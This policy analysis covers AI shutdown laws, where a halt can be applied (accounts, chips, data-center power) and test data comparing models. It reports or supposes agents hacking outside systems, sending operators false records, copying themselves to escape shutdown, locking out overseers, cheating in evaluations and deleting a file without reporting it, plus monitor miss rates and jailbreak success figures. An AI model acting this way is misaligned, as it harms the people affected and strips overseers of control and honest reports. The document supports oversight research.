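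The campaign group ControlAI supports the bill but wants more than this. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, it imagines a regulator who has evidence of an imminent emergency and must stop several companies at once, and it argues that governments have no infrastructure to do this. The bill would let the Secretary send several orders on one day, but each order would require a separate incident.

Resellers are easier to bring under an order. Amazon could be a covered company and receive its own order if it earns enough from reselling Claude.

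In a harder case, a scenario used by Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false records of what it is doing. The developer has no control over the altered agent or the machines, so under H.R. 9917 it could receive an order but couldn't carry it out. The firm could shut the agent down if it knew where it was running, but it probably doesn't earn $500 million from the technology, so the Secretary could not order it to.

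Downloaded models fall outside the bill. Lieu confirmed this in an interview reproduced in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and called open-weight models "a difficult problem" because people can change them freely after release. He did not rule out including them later in an alert system. But the bill tells CISA to consider how companies make weights available when it revises the definitions, so a later rule could cover companies that publish them. Such a company could switch off its own hosted service, but not the intruders' copy.

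### Europe and Asia

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The provider must build in the stop function. The organisation using the system appoints the people who can operate it, and public authorities may not operate it themselves.

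Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that found its triage system faulty would have to stop using it, but another hospital could keep using the same system until it reached the same conclusion. Perez points out that the organisation judges the risk largely by the provider's instructions and cannot independently inspect the model. Neither article helps against the intruders, who would be very unlikely to suspend their own use.

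Under Article 79, national authorities can require the company responsible for a risky system that breaks the Act's rules to fix, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. "Recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have. If the company doesn't act, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system, and if the measure is found justified at EU level, every member state has to follow. Article 82 provides for similar measures against a system that complies with the rules but is still dangerous. This procedure is better suited to a defective product than to an ongoing break-in.

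The provision closest to the official's first option is Article 93, which lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the forty texts Perez examined, only this one contains a binding power over a model that other companies' products are built on. The Commission would have to act against each rival's model separately.

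The Act also defines a class of models with *systemic risk*. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models have extra duties to assess and reduce risks, but the classification does not let the Commission switch off the whole class with one decision. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but each developer judges the risks of its own model.

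European law also makes it harder to identify the provider. A company that puts its name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider of that system. The firm that trained the underlying model, and may still be running it, must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access. Perez observes that the duty to act can move to the company less able to stop the system.

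South Korean law comes closer to giving the official a power they could use on the first morning. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown mechanism, so an agency head could order a company to use one it never installed.

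Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more completely than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension or recall. China's rules mostly cover services and content. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if its provider refuses to correct violations, and a company offering human-like companions must limit or stop the service if it finds a major security threat. Neither rule is designed to interrupt a model that other software is using.

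### California's two attempts

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The shutdown would have covered the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and changed. The bill extended the duty to operators of large computing clusters, including some companies that own machines but no models. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez credits it as the first such proposal to recognize that a shutdown has drawbacks of its own.

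Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a kill-switch requirement, in September 2024. On September 18, 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies' systems, he issued an executive order telling two state agencies to recommend by November 16 how California might require a kill switch. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

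The order does not switch anything off, and it does not yet require companies to build a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. What a switch would shut off is also undecided. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) refers to an emergency shutoff "for frontier models", which could mean one model at a time or all of them together. A separate proposal would place independent evaluators inside the companies. Whichever scope the state chooses, these evaluators might give an official better evidence, which is the subject of Perez's third question.

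### Drawing the line around a class

Most of these texts use a class of systems to decide which companies have duties, then allow governments to act against one company or model. They use different tests for membership in the class, and each test misses some cases.

H.R. 9917 classifies models by the dollar value of the computing used to train them. The bill doesn't specify which date's prices to use, so a model trained with $150 million of computing could drop out of the class if cloud prices halved and the government recalculated. The EU counts the computing operations used in training, which don't change with prices. Neither measure covers a cheap model distilled from an expensive one. The revenue test in H.R. 9917 also excludes a start-up with a very capable model and few customers, although its model may be just as useful to the intruders.

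As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act set requirements for risk management, auditing and incident reporting in tiers based on developer size, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion article on the congressman's website. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) groups Trahan's revised version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None was law as of December 4.

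The three differ in when they would apply. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Refusing a release has an advantage over halting a model later, because hospitals do not yet rely on the model for record-keeping and nobody has to replace it. But refusing one company's release does not affect an equivalent model already on sale.

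In their November overview of kill switches, Feldgoise and colleagues list two more federal proposals alongside Lieu's: Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. Both were still proposals at the time.

Only one of the American bills would halt a whole class of AI systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. A test based on traits would appeal to officials because it would cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities as readily as an expensive one. It would also apply to every company within the law's reach, so customers could not switch to a rival there.

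It is hard to decide which systems have the traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Reason opposes the ban, but a list of traits can easily have this effect. For example, an office assistant may have the same general ability to write and run code as the hospital intruders' agent. Someone also has to test each system repeatedly. A spending threshold is cruder, but companies can tell from their accounts whether they exceed it.

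### Objections and replies

Klaassen and Frazier object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it switches off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear on the first question. It names one official, requires consultation with two others and lets the company go to court. Korea's law, by contrast, lets the head of any central agency demand a shutdown and has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

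The objection is stronger on the other two matters. The bill lists the measures a company must be able to take, but its only guidance to the Secretary on choosing among them is that the response be proportionate. It also leaves unclear whether two products built on the same weights count as one system. The conditions for acting are detailed, but they are too narrow to cover early misuse and so broad that they cover trivial loss of control. Feldgoise and colleagues usefully suggest identifying the source of the incident, then the least disruptive measure that will stop it and the party that controls that measure. An official who followed this approach would often close an account.

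Some critics think the switch itself is dangerous. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. A legal duty to have a switch may be of little use in that situation. Whether a switch would make things worse depends on how a company builds it. A single remote command that stops a model everywhere would be a much more attractive target for hackers than the power to suspend one account at a time.

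Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 for a different reason. It argued that without American systems under control, "You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US" (quoted in Hale 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). This is the replacement problem on a national scale. If Britain stops its own developers, *d* is close to 1 and the replacement is abroad. The argument is strong against relying on a British switch to prevent superintelligence, but weaker against using one in an emergency like the hospital break-ins, where even a two-day halt in Britain might give the hospitals time.

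Someone making the argument in the United States would point to China, whose open-weight models are catching up with those of American companies. Lieu answers that the bill doesn't slow anyone down, and in the August interview compared it to crash testing for cars, saying that companies can build their models as they like, but someone must be able to shut a model down if it turns out to have a catastrophic flaw. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, goes further and argues that companies with reliable controls will win customers from those without them.

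The comparison with cars works best when a flaw affects only one AI model, because users can move to a safer one, just as owners of a car with bad brakes can switch to another make. If every make has the same bad brakes, recalling one sends its owners to cars that are no safer. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Lieu's interview addresses that case. The comparison is more convincing as an answer to fears about innovation, because a duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism costs a large provider little while nothing goes wrong, and the $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies.

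A further objection, from the German broadcaster DW, is that the government will depend on the cooperation of private companies even if the bill passes. The bill's fines and audits are meant to secure that cooperation, and they should work on a company that is able to comply. They can't help if the company has lost control of the system or another firm owns the machines. Perez notes that none of the measures in H.R. 9917 covers the servers on which an agent's program runs, the chips or the power supply. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

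## Engineering studies: where each kind of halt can be applied

Even with clear legal authority, the official in the hospital case would have to find someone able to stop the model. In a CSET analysis, Feldgoise and colleagues sort switches by *intervention level*, the place where they act. CSET is a policy research center at Georgetown University. The levels range from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and connections through which it reaches the outside world. They call whoever can operate a switch its *intervention owner*, which may not be the company that developed the model. Actions at the same level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network engineer can block one address or thousands, and a technician can disconnect one chip or a whole data center.

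The table below applies this approach to seven points.

| Point of action | Who controls it | Which unit it can isolate | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Provider or reseller | One customer, which is smaller than any of the four units | The customer's legitimate work |
| Access interface | Provider or reseller | A model version, a provider's whole service or, through filters, a capability at that provider | Products that depend on whatever it blocks |
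| Agent program | The program's maker or the business using it | The capability to act, in that program only | The agent's other tasks |
| Network | Internet and cloud companies, or the organisation under attack | Roughly, a provider | Other services at the same addresses |
| Chip | Data center operator or cloud company | A model version, if the operator knows which chips run it; a class, if chips need a license to run | Any other work on those chips |
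| Data center | Its operator | None of the four | Everything else in the building |
| Power supply | Utility or grid operator | None of the four | Everything in the building that has no backup power |

Laws and bills mostly refer to models, systems and capabilities, which an engineer can single out only near the top of this table. Further down, the switches act on addresses, machines and buildings. Switching off one building stops the many models running there, but a popular model keeps running in other buildings.

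Suppose a provider runs the hospital intruders' model in ten data centers, each of which also runs 30 unrelated services. Cutting the power to one data center would stop its 30 other services and leave the model with nine tenths of its capacity. To stop the model this way, the official would have to cut the power to all ten, which would also stop 300 other services. If the official missed one, the intruders might not notice any difference, because they need only a tiny part of the model's capacity.

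One advantage of the lower points is that they don't depend on the AI system's own software. Cutting the power to a chip stops an agent from running on it, even if the agent has taken over its controls and can ignore a command to stop.

### Accounts, interfaces and agent programs

Feldgoise and colleagues list four possible measures against someone misusing a commercial model, as in the hospital case: filtering the person's internet address, restricting access to the API, blocking the agent program, or disconnecting chips. Cutting off the person's account is the obvious first step, but it works only if the provider can tell its customers apart. Small Wars Journal recounts that when the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company could not check nationality at scale, so it shut the models down worldwide.

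At the access interface, the provider can refuse requests for one model version and keep answering requests for the others. The interface is therefore the best place to carry out an order to withdraw a single version, although every product that depends on that version breaks unless its maker has arranged a fallback.

Businesses can also buy switches for their agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that sends payments to the wrong place. The business disables the agent and blocks its access to other software until staff restore the last configuration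 known to work.

A switch of this kind stops the agent without stopping the model. The commentator Alex Goryachev points out that a business running an agent on someone else's model can take the agent offline within its own systems but has no authority beyond them. If a hospital stops its scheduling agent because the underlying model has a fault, every other hospital's agent keeps running on the same model. If only the agent program is faulty, stopping the model would be needlessly broad. The intruders in the hospital case control their own agent program, so nobody else can use its off switch. The model's provider could still refuse the program's requests if it can recognise them.

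All these measures depend on somebody noticing the problem. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a system in which an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. According to Axios, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

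Anthropic's published tests of its own monitoring show how much such a system can miss. The company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times. The monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The report covers Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the company designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary incidents. But if a monitor misses an attack altogether, the speed of the shutdown switch makes little difference.

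An official may also struggle to reach the right person. ControlAI warns that a developer who finds a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to contact the right people and persuade them to act. Feldgoise and colleagues' advice on preparing an order includes asking how to contact the owner of a switch and how to verify afterwards that the switch worked.

### Networks, chips and buildings

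Network engineers can cut off an AI system without touching the machines that run it. A hospital can block the address the intruders connect from, but the intruders can rent another within minutes. Disconnecting the intruders' server would last longer, but investigators would have to know where it was. The disconnected server would keep running, which would preserve evidence, but an agent on it could continue any work that didn't need an outside connection.

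Disconnecting a whole facility against its operator's will is much harder. Colgan and colleagues note that authorities would have to reach many private parties: the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the operator of the building. If the authorities miss one path, the system stays online. The study describes the legal powers for this task as poorly suited, untested, or both.

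A shutdown switch could be built into the chips themselves. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described one version to Hall: "Every minute, some message must come in." If the message from the authorities doesn't arrive, the chip stops working. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar chip that runs only with a valid license. Because the chip stops by default, an AI system can't keep it running just by blocking a shutdown command. It would have to forge the message or tamper with the chip.

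Such a switch would suit a class halt, because the authorities could withhold the message from every advanced chip at once. It wouldn't single out a model version unless the license also specified what the chip could run. It would also add a risk for hospitals, because a fault in the system that sends the messages could stop their models just as an order would.

Castro (2024) also objected on commercial grounds in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, arguing that these mechanisms could impose high costs on American chipmakers and make customers at home and abroad fear that the US government might shut down their computers. Foreign buyers would then have a reason to choose chips without the switch. The 2024 proposal would need every country with access to advanced chips to coordinate, and the designers would have to strengthen today's technology against determined attempts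 to bypass it.

The simplest way to shut down a data center is to ask its operator to do it. This fails if the operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its systems. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time.

### Cutting the electricity

An October 2026 study by Colgan and colleagues, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out six escalating responses: detection, voluntary disconnection from the network, shutting down the model, closing the facility, compulsory disconnection and cutting the electricity. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

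An official would try it only if the earlier steps had failed. For commercial or legal reasons, the developer might be unwilling to act, or it might be unable to because the system was acting on its own. The system might have turned its credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people might disagree about whether they had lost control of it. Colgan and colleagues stress that these failures could happen together, since a capable system could cause each of them by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

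The study's example is the altered hacking agent described earlier, which a mid-sized firm runs in rented space. The agent sends the firm false records and creates extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. But its machines are in an identifiable building. The study deliberately uses a case of middling severity, because in a milder emergency someone could stop the software, and in a catastrophe officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

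Even here, the study finds five failure modes that could defeat an order to cut the power. One is that the agent may be hard to locate. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it. Others are backup power and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for activity inside a building that harms people thousands of miles away. While the authorities sought a court order, the agent could copy itself elsewhere, including to machines outside the United States.

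The evidence on backup power comes from real outages. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where data centers are unusually concentrated, has had several episodes of this kind:

- In February 2025, a high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 data centers switched to backup power simultaneously. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*.
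- That summer, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County left data centers on backup power for several days, as Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, reports from state records.
- In July 2026, a group of data centers abruptly moved to backup power, removing about 3 percent of the demand on PJM, the regional grid, as Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

Many operators design their data centers to switch to backup power at the smallest sign of trouble, according to NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid (cited in Carrier Management, 2025). Cutting the grid connection would therefore trigger the equipment they installed to survive such a cut.

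Government emergency orders have also relied on backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their generators so that homes would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order authorized an electricity distributor to direct large customers to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both orders take data centers off the grid but let their computers keep running.

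An operator willing to obey an official's order to leave the generators off could shut down the machines instead, and nobody would need to cut the grid connection. Cutting it is most useful when the operator won't cooperate or can't be reached, but that is also when the generators are most likely to start. The authorities would then have to wait for the fuel to run out, stop new deliveries or send someone into the building.

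Some planned data centers will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that twelve projects, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, plan to use on-site power as their main supply. A utility could not shut them down by cutting off grid power. Their fuel suppliers might have some control, but a smaller off-grid center in Virginia kept running on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours.

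A class halt by power cut could also endanger the grid. Grid operators have to keep electricity supply and demand in balance, and when a large customer suddenly disconnects, there is too much power on the system. The February 2025 episode forced the grid operator to act quickly to avoid serious damage, and in July 2026 voltage disturbances reached Chicago. Deliberately disconnecting dozens of large data centers at once would cause the same kind of sudden drop in demand. Reducing their workloads in stages would be safer, but that again requires the data center operators to cooperate.

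PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users that would record where they are and whether they have brought their own power supply. It's meant for managing shortages, but it would also help an official find a data center and predict the effect of cutting its power. Smaller sites would probably not be listed.

The Brown study covers only American authority over data centers. It assesses law and infrastructure but does not test a shutdown. It also excludes agents that can move to new machines faster than people can find them and issue an order. Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown is unlikely to work against those agents.

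### What a class halt needs

An order to stop every system above a threshold requires preparation long before the emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assesses the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt and grades how ready each one was in 2025. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means the tool would take significant work to use in practice, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

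| Requirement | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting and monitoring data centers | Concentrating chips in a few registered data centers | Chips that verify their own location |
| Monitoring computing use | Setting limits on training computation; controls at the data center | Setting limits on ability; choosing which data centers to monitor; chips unsuited to training | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; limits on consumer hardware |
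| Limiting the spread of weights | Restricting open releases; controlled access for selected users | Protecting weights and research secrets | Models tied to particular hardware; models that resist retraining |

Locating chips comes first because inspectors can't visit a data center they don't know about. Authorities must find chips already sold as well as track new shipments. Monitoring then shows what the chips are doing, and limits on the spread of model weights keep a halted model from being run on unmonitored machines.

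The grades measure technical readiness and leave out political feasibility. Inspecting data centers counts as highly ready because inspectors could do it with existing methods, but a government would still have to let foreign inspectors in. The tools that would rely least on inspectors, such as chips that enforce limits themselves, are the least ready. Most of the plans the paper examines depend on at least some tools graded low.

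The paper also separates control over training a model, running it, and modifying it after initial training. In the hospital case, a government could halt all large training runs within a day without affecting the intruders, because their model already exists. A class halt meant to stop break-ins has to restrict the running of models, which takes less computing power than training and can happen in more places.

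In an emergency, investigators would also try to trace a rogue system to its hardware, for example through its internet address. To slow its spread, cloud companies, payment services and freelance job sites could check that their customers are real people. According to the paper, tracking down many copies on home computers could be effectively impossible.

### Why thresholds wear out

Governments can set a computing threshold with existing technology. But researchers keep finding better ways to design and train models, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computation each year, and more capable models can fall below a fixed threshold.

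Suppose the computation needed for a particular ability halves every year. If a model needs eight times the threshold when the order takes effect, a developer could build an equally able model with four times the threshold after one year, twice the threshold after two and exactly the threshold after three. After that, any further drop in the computation needed would put an equally able model outside the class.

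A threshold in dollars stops working sooner if computing also gets cheaper. If the price of each operation falls by 30 percent a year while the number of operations needed halves, the cost of reaching the same ability falls by 65 percent a year. A model that cost $800 million to train would cost $280 million after one year and $98 million after two, just under the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. These rates are illustrative, but any steady rate of improvement would eventually bring the cost below the threshold.

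A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up. At the first rate, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 percent of its original level within five years, and it would then cover many more companies, most of them doing harmless work. The regulator could instead test for dangerous abilities directly, but the 2025 paper rates defining such limits as only medium in readiness.

The erosion matters more for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a hospital with ten-year-old software takes a fixed level of skill. Once models trained with little computation have that skill, a threshold that covers only models trained with far more doesn't protect the hospital. If the main fear is a model far ahead of everyone's defenses, a fixed threshold may remain useful for longer, because developers of the most capable models tend to use both better methods and more computation.

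*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* acknowledges that unmonitored computers become more dangerous as AI methods improve. It therefore considers restricting research by tracking the work of key researchers, banning some lines of study and training AI models to refuse to help with them. These restrictions would keep a monitoring threshold effective for longer, but they would considerably reduce scientific freedom. The paper also acknowledges that the measures it describes would greatly expand government authority over AI.

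### What can still reach a downloaded model

A developer can't recall a downloaded model, because the copy runs on the user's own computer and sends the developer no requests. The developer may not know the copy exists, and publishing a safer version leaves the old one working.

Other companies may still be able to act. A site that distributes the model file can take it down, which slows new downloads but doesn't affect copies people already have. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can stop hosting it. A network owner can block an agent's connections, whichever model the agent uses.

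Cloud companies are particularly important for halting large models. If a model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, they alone fill about a terabyte of memory. Holding them takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, more than most people own. Many users therefore rent the machines, and the rental company can close an account or switch off the chips if it learns what the customer is doing. It may not learn in time, because it doesn't necessarily inspect what customers run.

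This control no longer works when the model is small enough to run on a desktop computer, or when the intruders own enough chips to run it themselves. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but better training methods make small models more capable. A licensing system built into new chips might eventually reach some private machines, but not those still using older chips.

Developers have more options before release. They could keep the weights private and offer controlled access to selected users, or one day build models that run only on approved hardware. Either choice would remove some of what people want from an open release, including the assurance that no company or government can take the model away.

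The measures left for copies scattered around the world are extreme. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three for use in an imminent catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to counter the rogue system. Nobody could justify the first two as a response to the hospital break-ins, since both would do far more damage to hospitals than the intruders had done.

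### Essential services and graduated measures

Less drastic halts can also damage services that people need. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that interruptions in data centers can endanger vital national functions, because government, defense and infrastructure increasingly depend on AI. It argues for keeping these computers running in a crisis. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and advises organisations to plan for one.

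People usually reply that a halt need not stop everything at once, because a provider can begin with milder steps like those listed in the AI Kill Switch Act. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, described a kill switch to Hall as a collection of actions that "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system, and added that companies have to decide on these responses in advance.

Providers could also exempt essential users from a broad halt by closing ordinary accounts and continuing to serve a list of hospitals, power companies and emergency services. This would avoid much of the harm that the objection describes, and technically the provider mainly needs to know who holds each account. But the intruders are already inside the hospitals' networks. If they steal a hospital's credentials, they can use the model through an account that the government has chosen to protect, so the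 provider would have to issue new credentials and watch exempt accounts closely.

Graduated measures protect services best when the fine controls still work. They are of no use in a data center that its operator can only turn on or off. They also take time, and Colgan and colleagues' hacking agent adapts faster than the people responding to it. An official who tries the gentlest measure first may give such an agent time to create more credentials before the next measure takes effect.

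## Tests that compare models: is the danger peculiar to one?

Halting one model achieves most when the models that replace it lack its fault. The earlier calculation for the hospital case used an even chance of that, which was only a guess. Several groups have now run many models through the same tests, and for some kinds of fault their results give a better estimate.

### A common fault at very different rates

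The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. Each task hides a string of characters in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find it by breaking in, within set rules. AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks those rules or goes outside the task to get the answer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked machines that were not the target.

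The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers only five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. One of them, GPT-5.4, cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs. The true rates may be higher, because AISI detected cheating with an AI monitor, which can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. AISI takes this to mean that how a developer trains a model has a large effect on how often it cheats.

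A wider test the same month had a similar result. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks each, and all but one model cheated. Cheating occurred in 37.1 percent of the runs that appeared to succeed.

An official who switches off one model for cheating will probably send its users to another model that cheats. But the substitution formula depends on how often the replacement misbehaves compared with the original, and those rates differ enormously between models.

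The best evidence on whether the danger is peculiar to one model comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents running on 20 different models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Average cheating rates range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

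### Putting the rates into the formula

Suppose an official halts Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and all of its use moves to a single replacement.

| Replacement | Cheating rate | Total cheating after the move | Share of use that must move before the halt backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Falls by 80% | Never backfires |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Falls by 73% | Never backfires |
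| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | No change | Never backfires |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Almost doubles | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 3.4 times as much | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4.5 times as much | 22% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12 times as much | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15 times as much | 7% |

The same order could therefore remove four fifths of the cheating or almost double it, depending on whether people switch to Astra or Neon. If they split between models, a small share of use going to a model that cheats more can outweigh a large share going to one that cheats less. If 95 percent of the use went to Astra and 5 percent to Flash, total cheating would fall by only about 5 percent.

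Models from one company can differ as much in how much they cheat as models from rival companies. If an official withdrew Gemini 3.8 Flash and its users moved to Gemini 4 Neon, their agents would cheat 87 percent less. Shutting down Google as a provider would take Neon away too. Falling back on an older model can also make the problem worse. If Anthropic moved Fable 5.2's work to Opus 5, its customers would get more than three times as much cheating, so whoever plans a fallback has to test it for the fault in question rather than rely on its age.

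All of this assumes that users give the replacement the same work, with the same instructions and the same access to their files. It also assumes that the rates in Gray Swan's scenarios hold for that work, and that every instance of cheating does equal harm. The last assumption is doubtful, since a model that often skips a routine check may do less damage than one that occasionally deletes somebody's files.

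The measured rates are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, which has the same measured rate as Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2's true rate were 7.8 percent, moving to Neon would make almost no difference. If it were 1.2 percent, moving to Neon would make cheating more than six times as common, and moving to Astra would reduce cheating by only a third. Flash would be far worse than Fable 5.2 at either end of the range. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

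Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis ran every task under three sets of instructions, and the strictest, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. That reduction of about three quarters is nearly as large as the one that switching from Fable 5.2 to Astra would bring on Gray Swan's test. An official might get much of the benefit of a halt, at least for a while, by having the provider change its instructions. This fix isn't dependable, because eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter wording.

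### The ranking depends on the fault

A model that rarely cheats may be weak in other ways. Gray Swan also tests *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on that test. If a hospital's agent had been following instructions planted in patients' emails, Neon might be a good replacement, even though it would be a poor replacement for an agent that cheats.

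The hospital case depends on whether the next model will help the intruders. Gray Swan measures something similar, the chance that one attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds, but for chemical weapons rather than hacking. That chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. An official might conclude that moving misusers from Neon to Astra would remove three quarters of the danger.

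That would be too optimistic, because a determined person tries more than once. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76 percent of the time against Astra and 99.7 percent of the time against Neon. The success rate against Neon would then be less than a third higher than against Astra, instead of four times as high. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and providers close accounts, but Faisal notes that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Differences between models' safeguards are a better guide to casual misuse than to misuse by people who keep trying.

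### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Some faults are plain errors. If the hospitals' transcription model writes down the wrong dose, switching it off helps only if its replacement gets the dose right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. Two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the actual average was 60 percent. In the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, usually with more options. Random picks would agree 13 percent of the time, but the actual average was 42 percent.

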